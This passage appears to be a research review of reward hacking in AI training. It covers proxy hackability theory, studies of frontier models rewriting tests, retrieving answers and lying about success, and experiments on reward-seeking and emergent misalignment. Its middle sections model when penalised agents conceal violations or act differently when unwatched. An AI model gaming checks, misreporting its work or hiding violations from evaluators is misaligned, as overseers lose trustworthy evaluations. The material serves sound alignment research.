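In OpenAI's racing game, a boat circled to collect points, which were a proxy for finishing the race. This is a clear case of reward hacking. The boat didn't tamper with anything, since the game counted its points correctly, and it probably wasn't reward-seeking either. Rogero writes that simple algorithms of this kind found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident, and training then reinforced it. Reward hacking therefore doesn't require a learner to understand its evaluator or intend to cheat.

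In 2018, John Zech and colleagues described a program that was meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but had partly learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from. This helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, but it did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals.

Suppose that two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and that 90% of the scans from one and 10% of those from the other show pneumonia. A program that recognises only the hospital will be right about 90% of these scans, but it will have no basis for diagnosing scans from a third hospital.

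Rogero counts the X-ray program as reward hacking. This fits the definition above if the proxy is accuracy on the training scans and the aim is to recognise the disease anywhere. But while the boat got points it shouldn't have, the X-ray program earned its score on every scan by giving the right answer, so correcting the scores could not have fixed the problem. The program needed scans on which the hospital and the disease pointed to different answers. Every training scan also came with its correct label, so even an instructive signal did not prevent the problem.

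### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy can be trusted however the learner happens to improve on it. Write J₁(π) for the average total reward of policy π under the true reward function, and J₂(π) for its average total under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Reward hacking is possible when a learner can improve its proxy score by switching to a policy that does worse at the real task. If no pair of policies allows this, the proxy and true reward functions are unhackable.

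One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards the robot only for the attic, this proxy reward is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If the owner rewards it for both the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because any gain on it is worth at least 1 to the owner, which makes up for losing the kitchen.

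The second proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it could also clean a room with some probability, it could raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. For example, a policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 50% of the time averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 in true reward. If the robot switches to cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, it averages 0.6 on both, so the proxy rises by 0.1 and the true reward falls by 0.9.

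This happens in general. Both average rewards are weighted sums of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Unless the two sums rise and fall together, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other, and a policy made of probabilities can always change by a small amount. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a set of policies leaves room for small changes in every direction, two reward functions are unhackable only in two uninteresting cases. Either at least one of them gives every policy the same value, or both put all the policies in exactly the same order. (Potential-based shaping belongs to the second case, since it adds the same amount to every policy's total.)

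The set of all stochastic policies leaves this much room. Restricting the set to good learners, meaning policies within some fixed margin of the best proxy score, doesn't help, and neither does restricting it to policies that are almost deterministic.

Finite sets of policies are more promising. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward on such a set, there is a proxy that is unhackable, isn't constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out what it calls a minor oversight in the proof, which also requires that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line. For example, if there are only two policies and the true reward favours one, any proxy that distinguishes between them must either agree with the true reward or reverse its ranking.

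For infinite sets of policies without room in every direction, it is only partly known when interesting unhackable pairs exist. Skalse and colleagues give one example of a set that allows such a pair and one that doesn't. Language models may fall into this category, because a model has far fewer weights than there are possible texts. The policies it can reach therefore probably don't leave room in every direction, in which case the main theorem doesn't apply.

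The result for finite sets shows that a safe proxy exists, but it gives designers limited help because constructing one requires knowing the true reward.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical but also notes that it is strict. A proxy is hackable if it reverses the true reward's ranking of even one pair of policies, even if the difference is tiny or no learner would ever find the pair. Skalse and colleagues observe that a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning its job, so it hardly matters that its proxy would undervalue doing so. They suggest ignoring small differences, or weighting each reversal by how likely it is to come up in training. How often hacking happens is an empirical question. In one study they cite, researchers built deliberately imperfect proxies for nine settings, and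 optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

### Rewarding the means

Designers and human graders often reward progress towards a goal as well as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that this can lead to very bad outcomes even when the reward for progress is small.

The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which is worth 0. From there it occasionally gets the chance to enter an intermediate state, which is worth −1, and from the intermediate state it can move to the goal, which is worth a large positive amount. After the goal it returns to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

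Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the agent waits 100 steps on average in the common state. One full round takes 102 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the designer replaces the intermediate state's penalty with a bonus of 5, a full round earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises this proxy therefore stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst any policy can get.

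With these numbers, the agent gets stuck whenever the average wait exceeds 19 steps. Marklund and colleagues conclude that the danger is greatest when the goal is hard to revisit and the means are easy to repeat. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they say their exact definition of confusing means with ends is probably too strict for real settings.

Reward functions learned from people can have the same flaw. When a person compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour, she may prefer the clip that ends closer to the goal because she expects good things to follow. A common learning method assumes that she judged only what happened in the clip, so the learned reward treats being close to the goal as good in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips are only one move long, the method can learn only these expectations. They suspect this is why an agent trained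 with a learned reward on the game *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung.

Potential-based shaping would avoid the trap, because without discounting it pays nothing for staying in a state.

### Penalties are proxies too

A trainer who sees an agent cheating can add a penalty for cheating, but the penalty applies only to attempts that a detector flags. The detector will miss some cheating, flag some honest attempts, or both.

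Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and cheats in 100 of them. A detector flags 80 of the 100 cheats and 45 (5%) of the 900 honest attempts. If every flagged attempt is penalized, 36% of the 125 penalties fall on honest work, while 20 cheats escape. An honest attempt might look like cheating if, for example, the test itself was faulty and the agent had to fix it.

In this example, an agent that always cheated in a way the detector misses would never get a penalty, while an agent that never cheated would get one in 5% of its attempts. The trainer wants the second agent, but the first scores better on the penalty, so the penalty is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. Making the penalty ten times as large would only widen the gap between their scores.

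The theorem also applies when the penalty is combined with a reward for passing tests, because the total is another reward function. A good detector can remove many of the most likely hacks, which may be very useful in practice, but the agent still learns from the detector's output rather than from the errors themselves.

Lists of forbidden actions leave a similar gap. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain commands that agents had used to reach the code-hosting site GitHub, the agents tried others. The team wanted to stop agents from looking up the answers, but the list covered only some commands.

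### How often models exploit their tests

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a June 2025 post by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described leading models that modified tests or scoring code, or found the existing answer that the evaluator checked against. Telling the models not to cheat had little effect. Rogero reproduces METR figures in which models hacked in 80% of attempts with the original prompt. The rate was still 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and 95% when it asked for only the methods the designer likely intended. With the two most effective prompts, it was 70%.

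Rates of reward hacking in 2026 were also high on some tasks. Rogero cites a METR report that found Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks. In June, the coding company Cursor used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard software benchmark. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

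These percentages measure different things. METR counted all attempts to hack, while Cursor counted only successful ones. The retrieved patches may also have fixed the bugs. Retrieving an existing fix can be good practice at work, but it is a hack in a benchmark meant to test whether a model can write one. Like any detector, an auditing model can also be wrong.

Tests are designed to give models difficult tasks and a score to pursue, so they may overstate how often models cheat elsewhere. Rogero also reports an August 2026 study in which the research group Transluce searched transcripts of real coding work for agents that lied about succeeding or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce found high rates of both and classed nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe.

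The evidence on whether stronger models cheat more is mixed. Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same general trend, but the exception was Anthropic's Claude models. *SpecBench* found that more capable models hacked less. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same testing software.

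Part of the disagreement may come from how often the models get stuck. Suppose a weaker model solves half its tasks honestly and cheats on half of the rest, so it cheats on 25% of all tasks. A stronger model solves 90% honestly and cheats on all of the rest, so it cheats on 10%. The stronger model cheats less often overall but is twice as likely to cheat when stuck. This effect disappears on *ImpossibleBench*, where no honest solution can pass. The effect can't explain the whole disagreement, since most stronger models still cheated more on Cursor's benchmark, which has honest solutions. But it fits another result in Rogero's survey, where models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes began to hack on harder versions.

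MIRI has long argued that advanced AI is dangerous, and a survey of striking incidents will include more failures than uneventful runs. But the survey reports the conflicting findings, and most of its figures come from other organisations. It supports the conclusion that leading models in 2026 exploit tests often enough to distort both evaluation and training, though not any single rate for all of them. Rogero also cites experiments by Anthropic in which reward hacking generalised to other misbehaviour.

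### The goblins

Proxies can also teach harmless habits that nobody wanted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A "Nerdy" personality that users could then choose produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in ChatGPT's other responses.

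OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful, nerdy style. It found that in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to score responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same tasks, so creature words had become an easy way to score well for playfulness.

The trainers applied the reward only when the instructions for the Nerdy personality were present, but mentions of goblins rose in nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks the habit first spread beyond the Nerdy personality and that reusing the model's own outputs as training examples then reinforced it. The company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more than its predecessor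 did.

There is good evidence that the reward favored creature words. The explanation of how the habit spread is less certain, because it rests mainly on two rates rising together, and OpenAI doesn't describe training a matching model without the reward. Still, the case shows that a training signal may affect behavior outside the conditions its designers intended, and a penalty applied in only one kind of conversation could do the same.

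### Measuring reward-seeking

A rewarded habit is enough to explain the goblins, so they don't show that the model wanted to please its grader. High scores also can't show whether it did, because a model that seeks reward and a model that cares about the task behave the same way when the grader rewards what the designers want.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it is trying to satisfy the grader rather than the user. In one test, a user asked a partly trained OpenAI model for a random odd number, while a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4. But models may act on such beliefs without writing them down. They may also recognise an obvious conflict between user and grader as a test, and do what the user asked because they think the real grader will reward that.

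Højmark and colleagues therefore used training to change what models believed about their graders, without mentioning graders in the task. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals, written as though the belief were true.

1. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards one style of code, say list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list), and users prefer ordinary loops.
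2. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used list comprehensions.
4. They subtracted the second copy's rate from the first's.

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is +40 percentage points and the model leans towards the grader. A model that follows users would have a negative gap. The researchers had to set the grader's preference against another party's because, in early trials with only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it. They also ran versions with OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law in place of the users.

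They applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Averaged over fourteen sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during reinforcement learning, while gaps between the other parties changed relatively little. This counts against the idea that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents, because that should have widened every gap.

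The next experiment replaced code style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and leadership that demands honesty, and the other set swapped the two goals.

| Stage of training | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
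|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it received any documents. The documents about a ruthless grader therefore barely changed its behaviour, while those about an honest grader changed it greatly. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

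The method also picked out models known to reward hack. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to alter their test files. The average gap in code style was 86 points in the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The documents didn't mention altering tests, so the first model seems to have learned something broader than how to alter them.

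Højmark and colleagues hypothesise that a reward-seeking model penalised for breaking promises may learn only that this grader punishes broken promises, and go on choosing its actions by what it predicts graders will reward. They did not test this in these experiments.

The rising trend also comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the versions tested were unfinished. A small gap could mean either that a model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. The researchers had to revise their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably. Training on the documents produces a new model, which may differ from the original in unintended ways. The method compares only the parties the researchers chose, so it would miss any other party that influenced the model more than the grader did.

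The method also cannot distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval as an end from one that pursues it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Both would follow the grader in every test described here, but the second would have no reason to continue once graders could no longer affect whether it achieved its goals.

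## When a penalised agent corrects its behaviour and when it conceals it

An agent that chooses its actions by the reward it expects from a grader faces much the same decision as a person tempted to break the law. The formal economic study of that decision began with Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that people commit an offence when its expected utility (the average worth of its possible outcomes to them) exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts. A government can therefore reduce crime with heavier fines or more convictions, and better-paid legal work should reduce it too.

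### A payoff model

Suppose a coding agent can respond to a failing test by repairing the program, by openly rewriting the test, or by rewriting the test and disguising the change. Repairs take longer and sometimes fail, so honest work is worth 0.6 on average. A violation is worth 1, but the evaluator catches 80% of open violations and fines the agent an amount f each time. Disguising the change costs the agent 0.1 and lowers its chance of getting caught to 20%. As in Becker's formula, an agent that gets caught keeps its gain and pays the fine out of it. The average payoffs are

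- honest work: 0.6
- open violation: 1 − 0.8f
- concealed violation: 1 − 0.1 − 0.2f = 0.9 − 0.2f

The open violation yields more than the concealed one when 1 − 0.8f > 0.9 − 0.2f, which holds for fines below 1/6. The concealed violation yields more than honest work when 0.9 − 0.2f > 0.6, which holds for fines below 1.5. Honest work yields the most only when the fine is above 1.5.

| Fine | Honest work | Open violation | Concealed violation | Best choice | Attempts in which the evaluator catches a violation |
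|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.88 | Open violation | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Concealed violation | 20% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 | Concealed violation | 20% |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.50 | Honest work | 0% |

When the trainer raises the fine from 0.1 to 1, the agent still breaks the rule in every attempt, but detected violations fall by three quarters, so the trainer may conclude that the fine is working. If the agent could not conceal violations, any fine above 0.5 would be enough to make it follow the rule.

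In Becker's theory, if offenders care only about averages, deterrence depends on the fine multiplied by the chance of conviction. A government could then save money on police by convicting very few offenders and fining them enormously. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, added that offenders can also reduce their chance of getting caught. Doing so takes effort that is wasted, so the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. In the example, raising the fine from 0.1 to 1 prevents no violations and adds 0.1 of wasted effort to every attempt.

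Heavier fines can also lead the agent to use a better disguise. Suppose one is available that lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2 but that the evaluator sees through only 5% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.8 − 0.05f. This is more than the agent gets with the cheap disguise once the fine passes 2/3, and more than it gets from honest work until the fine reaches 4. A fine of 2, which was enough to deter violations when only the cheap disguise was available, now leads the agent to hide them more carefully.

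Trainers can change other things besides the fine. The next table shows the original three options with one number changed at a time.

| Change | Concealment pays best for fines | Honest work pays best for fines |
|---|---|---|
| None | between 1/6 and 1.5 | above 1.5 |
| The evaluator catches every open violation | between 1/8 and 1.5 | above 1.5 |
| The evaluator catches half of concealed violations | between 1/3 and 0.6 | above 0.6 |
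| Honest work is worth 0.8 | between 1/6 and 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| The evaluator wrongly fines 5% of honest work | between 1/6 and 2 | above 2 |
| The task is impossible, so honest work is worth 0 | between 1/6 and 4.5 | above 4.5 |
| The evaluator never catches concealed violations | above 1/8 | never |

Catching more open violations makes the agent switch to concealment at a lower fine, but it doesn't reduce the fine needed to make the agent honest. If the evaluator never catches concealed violations, they are always worth 0.9 and no fine is large enough. No fine is large enough either if the evaluator fines honest work as often as concealed violations, because the fine then lowers the payoff of both equally.

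An honest agent given an impossible task reports failure. If reporting failure earns nothing, concealment has the higher expected reward, 0.9 − 0.2f, until the fine f reaches 4.5, three times the original threshold. The unpassable tests in *ImpossibleBench* put models in this position, and rewarding them for admitting failure would lower the threshold.

### What the model assumes

The payoff model's strongest assumption is that the agent finds every option and knows its payoff. In training, an agent learns only from the options it tries. Suppose the fine is 1 and the agent starts out violating openly in 60% of attempts, working honestly in 39% and concealing in 1%. Concealment has the highest payoff, but the payoff of honest work is also well above the agent's average of 0.36, and the agent works honestly far more often than it conceals. On average, a policy-gradient update therefore raises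 the logit of honest work by about 0.09 and that of concealment by about 0.003. The agent replaces open violations mostly with honest work, and concealment can overtake honest work later only if the agent keeps trying it. If the agent never tries concealment, it learns to work honestly under a fine of 1, contrary to the table.

An agent can also learn to conceal violations when honest work is the best choice, as it is with a fine of 2. If the agent has never produced an honest repair, it will move from open violations, worth −0.6, to concealed ones, worth 0.5. Penalties shift probability towards other actions the agent already takes, so what it did before the penalty may matter as much as the size of the fine.

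Another assumption in the model is that the agent keeps its gain when caught. Many trainers would take back the reward for a flagged attempt, which is the same as an extra fine of 1. In that case, an additional fine of 0.5 is enough to make honest work the most rewarding option.

Finally, the agent is indifferent to risk. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment, which in his theory would mean that offenders like risk. The policy gradient follows average scores, so indifference to risk is a reasonable approximation for a trained program that gets enough samples. With few samples, a large penalty that the agent rarely incurs may have no effect on training.

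### Evaluators who see only part of the work

In the payoff model, the evaluator has a fixed chance of catching each kind of violation, but a human evaluator looks at what is visible and guesses the rest. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses how this affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of runs, trainers fit a reward function to their choices, and the agent learns to maximise that function.

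In their analysis, the person sees only some of what happened in each run, forms a belief about the rest and tends to choose the run that seems better. The agent therefore learns to maximise how good a run looks, G_obs, rather than how good it is, G. The person's overestimation error, E⁺, is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error, E⁻, is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't.

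Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong, compared with the truly best policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the average overestimation error is higher, and the policy's runs look better on average.
- Overjustification: the average underestimation error is lower, and the policy's runs are actually worse on average.

In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, gave Daniel Filan the example of a child who has to clean the house but would rather play. Sweeping the dirt under the couch would be deceptive inflation. The child could also carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see him working. This is overjustification, because it gives them a true belief but takes longer and interrupts their television.

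Lang and colleagues proved that when RLHF produces a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse, it must show at least one of two faults. On average, the person overestimates its return more than the best policy's, or underestimates it less. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the person sees. In every run, the return the person perceives (G_obs) equals the true return (G) plus any overestimate (E⁺) minus any underestimate (E⁻), so the same holds for the averages. If a policy looks better but is worse, its average G_obs is higher and its average G is lower, so its average E⁺ must be higher or its average E⁻ lower.

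One of their examples is an assistant that installs software while the person sees only a log. The assistant can suppress its error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an installation succeeds half the time and that a success is worth 5, a visible failure −3 and a hidden failure −4. A success produces the same message whether or not errors are suppressed. The average value is ½ × 5 − ½ × 3 = 1 without suppression and ½ × 5 − ½ × 4 = 0.5 with it, so suppressing errors is worse.

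When the log is silent, however, the person can't tell a hidden failure from an installation the assistant never attempted, which is worth 0. If she thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, silence looks worth −1 to her. Suppressing errors then appears to average ½ × 5 − ½ × 1 = 2, and RLHF favours it. Once she thinks a hidden failure is more than 75% likely, silence looks worse than an error message, and RLHF no longer favours suppressing errors. In simulations of their own version, Lang and colleagues found that the trained agent changed its behaviour at exactly the level of suspicion they had predicted.

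An evaluator's suspicion can also teach an agent unwanted behaviour. In another example, a successful installation produces no message unless the assistant turns on long, detailed logs that the person would rather not read. A simulated evaluator who was only 10% confident that silence meant success trained an agent to produce the long logs, which is overjustification. One who was 90% confident trained an agent to skip the installation, because doing nothing also produces no message.

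Overjustification is a fault only when judged by performance on the immediate task. Filan suggested that someone worried about an AI's mistakes, or planning to improve the next version, might gladly accept worse performance in exchange for the extra information.

Telling the learning algorithm what the person believes about the parts she can't see helps, but not always. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. It found the truly best policy in three, though they attributed one of those to luck. In the installation example, a success with errors suppressed looks the same to the person as a success without suppression, so her choices can't show whether she would value them differently. The method also requires knowing her beliefs exactly, and the simulations supplied them.

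If the person knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, its runs would look, on average, as good as they were, and the problem would disappear. For example, someone who knew that the assistant always suppressed its errors would read every silent log as a failure. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Their theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons and a policy that has fully maximised appearances, so it doesn't show how close real training comes to doing so.

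Emmons told Filan that he and his co-authors deliberately defined deception so that it applies even to an agent that learns by trial and error and has no idea what the evaluator believes.

### Byrnes: penalties teach agents not to get caught

An agent that stumbled on a way to hide errors may simply repeat it. In *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes (2025) argues that a future AI that learned the way brains do would go further and "scheme", meaning that it would appear cooperative while secretly looking for chances to do serious harm. His argument applies to rewards that depend only on visible behaviour and its results, including scores from tests, trained graders and people who judge finished work.

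1. An agent can learn from penalties to follow a rule only by sometimes breaking it.
2. No evaluator catches every violation, especially in borderline cases.
3. The rewards therefore support "follow the rule" inconsistently, but support "follow the rule unless you can get away with breaking it" consistently.
4. Over time, the agent's motivation shifts to the rule that the rewards support consistently.

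Byrnes argues that the agent can learn the exception rather than the simpler rule without it, because learning programs handle exceptions well when these predict reward. For example, a program that plays *Pac-Man* can learn to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue.

Trainers could also set traps, giving the agent an apparently safe chance to misbehave and penalising it when it does. Byrnes thinks this would teach the agent only which chances are traps. Likewise, a prisoner punished for several escape attempts still wants to escape, and he will walk out if a riot later leaves the gate open and unguarded.

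A commenter Byrnes credits as Rohin objected that evaluators only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them, and that AI assistants could help them keep up as the agent improves. Byrnes granted that this might keep an agent from drifting far towards serious deception. He claimed only that the agent would still want to break the rules if it were sure of getting away with it. By analogy, a child who loves climbing trees may sincerely want to climb Everest, even though his parents can easily stop him.

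Byrnes admits that the simple version of his argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning doesn't generally find the highest-scoring policy. He also applies the argument mainly to AI that learns like a brain. He extends it to language models only if most of their competence comes from reinforcement learning, which he thought was not yet true in 2025.

Byrnes favours a reward that also depends on what the agent is thinking, as he believes human social instincts do. Another commenter pointed out that an agent might learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity that such a reward looks for, so any imperfect version could have the same problem. Byrnes partly agreed.

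### Turner: reward need not become a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputes the idea that agents trained on rewards come to want rewards. He gives the example of eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it. If those thoughts were about friends and a nearby pizza shop, the person becomes more likely to have similar thoughts again. The person becomes more focused on reward mainly if they were already thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be.

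Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The rewards strengthen whatever helps it recognise and pick up rubbish. When the robot later discovers the button, it has no particular reason to press it, because thoughts about the button have never earned a reward. Selecting agents for high reward doesn't guarantee that they will seek reward either. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet most people don't make that their main goal.

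Turner's essay originally stated that reward strengthens the computations that preceded it. He withdrew this as a general claim in November 2022 and now writes that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. He also limited the essay to policy-gradient methods, and had not analysed what changes when the agent starts out as a language model. Such a model has read a lot about graders and rewards, so it may think about them from the start. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments with o3, reward-seeking grew during training, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also reports early signs of similar motives.

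Byrnes and Turner disagree less than their titles suggest. Byrnes doesn't assume that the agent wants reward. An agent that wants to write a good scientific paper might also break rules when nobody is looking, if doing so had helped before. Turner doesn't rule out learned concealment, but in his account the result depends on how the agent came to get away with a violation.

Suppose again that an agent writes a patch that passes its tests but misses a rare case. If the agent overlooked the case, the reward strengthens careless patch writing. If it first looked up which cases the tests covered, the reward also strengthens the habit of looking for gaps in the evaluation. The two patches may be identical, but an agent that has learned to look for gaps is more likely to find new ways to cheat on other tasks.

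### Whether the agent can predict detection

Some penalties clearly do correct behaviour, and there is reason to expect this where detection is reliable and honest alternatives are common. In the payoff model, if honest work is worth 0.8 and the evaluator catches 60% of concealed violations, honest work is the best choice at any fine above 0.25, and concealment is never the best choice. Solomon's review of animal experiments also supports this, since mild punishment had lasting effects when the animal had another route to food.

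Reliability depends on whether the agent can tell which attempts the evaluator is watching, as well as on the share of violations caught. Suppose the evaluator watches 80% of attempts and catches every violation in them, and the agent can't disguise its violations. If the agent can't tell which attempts are watched, a violation earns 1 − 0.8f on average, and any fine f above 0.5 deters it, even though unwatched violations still earn the full reward.

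If the agent can tell when it is being watched, it does best to work honestly then and break the rule otherwise. It averages 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68, compared with 0.6 for constant honesty. The size of the fine doesn't matter because the agent never incurs it. An unreliable clue may also be enough to make violations worthwhile. If a clue that the evaluator isn't watching is right 90% of the time, a violation averages 1 − 0.1f, which beats honest work until the fine, f, reaches 4. If the clue is right 99% of the time, the fine would have to reach 40 to remove the advantage.

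Byrnes's third step is therefore strongest when the evaluator's misses follow a pattern the agent can learn. A fixed test suite misses the same cases every time, and a hurried reviewer may regularly skip the longest files. Random inspections have no such pattern, so Rohin's lower standard seems achievable with them even if many violations go undetected.

Random inspections don't settle what an agent would do if it became sure that nobody was checking. An agent that calculates payoffs would stop working honestly, because it would have lost its only reason to be honest. If training had strengthened honest habits, the agent might carry on, much as Solomon and Wynne's dogs kept jumping after the experimenters turned off the shock. The central disagreement is whether penalties produce an agent whose honesty depends on how likely it thinks it is to get caught, and how often this happens in the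 kind of system people actually train.

An experiment could test when penalties lead to correction and when they lead to concealment by training copies of one model on the same tasks with the same penalty. The copies would differ in how often the evaluator caught violations, whether a visible clue predicted which violations it would miss, and how often an honest solution could pass. The experimenters would need to check every attempt separately and completely, because the evaluator counts fewer violations when the model conceals more of them. They would then give each copy unfamiliar rules and convincing evidence that nobody was checking.

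If Byrnes is right, even copies that rarely got away with anything should break the new rules once they expect not to be caught. On Turner's account, this should happen mainly in copies that had paid attention to detection during training. If reliable detection and honest alternatives are enough, violations should become rare above some level of both, and stay rare when the checking stops. Whether they stay rare would be the hardest to test, because a copy that suspected a hidden evaluator would behave well to avoid being caught, and the experimenters could mistake this for a lasting habit of honesty.

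## What penalties have done to trained language models

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when training rewards it for cheating on tests. They told a model about several ways to pass programming tests without solving the problem, either in its instructions or in invented documents added to its earlier training. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks where those exploits worked, in environments from Anthropic's own product training.

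The model learned the exploits, and its behaviour elsewhere got worse. Rogero reports that deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research became drastically more common. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

Up to this point training had rewarded the exploits, so the result provides little evidence about penalties. Anthropic then trained the model with RLHF, which does penalise responses that people would rate poorly. The misbehaviour disappeared from casual chats but continued in more complex tasks. A company that tested the model only in casual chats would have concluded that the penalties had worked.

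This is not very surprising if the RLHF consisted mostly of conversations, because the model would rarely have received a score for its behaviour in other settings. The same weights produce its behaviour in conversations and in those other settings, so some of the improvement could have carried over, but evidently not enough did.

### A partial replication

Outsiders couldn't check this result directly because Anthropic's models and training environments are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), rebuilt the experiment with public models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters.

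In one version, the instructions described three exploits and asked the model not to use them. A response still earned four points for passing the tests, even if it used an exploit, and one point for putting its reasoning in the right format. All four models learned to exploit the tests under most of the settings the researchers tried. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) similarly reports that prohibitions delayed and reduced exploits in four other models but did not prevent them.

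In another version, the models learned about the exploits only from invented documents. Both Olmo models then used the exploits during reinforcement learning, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The spread to other misbehaviour was much less consistent than the cheating itself. The researchers gave the models six tests of misbehaviour and averaged the results. The highest average in the documents-only version was 12.8%, for a run of the smaller Olmo model. In that run, the model misbehaved 65% of the time on a test called Frame Colleague and no more than 5.5% on any other, so Frame Colleague alone contributed almost 11 of the 12.8 points. When the models had learned about the exploits from their instructions, the highest average was 6.4%.

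Golechha and colleagues also trained control models in the same way but with the exploits disabled. The larger Olmo model clearly misbehaved more than its control. The comparison was less clear for the smaller one, because its control's behaviour had also worsened slightly. In two of the four models, the documents raised the rate of misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, so rewards for cheating can't explain that part of the increase. This had not happened in Anthropic's experiment.

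The replication therefore supports the claim that models readily learn to exploit tests, and gives weaker support to the claim that this behaviour spreads. For most runs, the researchers tested a hand-picked version of the model from just after cheating peaked, so the rates may not represent other stages of training. They studied how misbehaviour spreads, but not how RLHF affects it afterwards.

### Misbehaviour that depends on context

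If later training can correct a model's conversations without changing the rest of its behaviour, ordinary safety tests may miss the problems that remain. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) looked for such problems in models trained on a mixture of good and bad examples.

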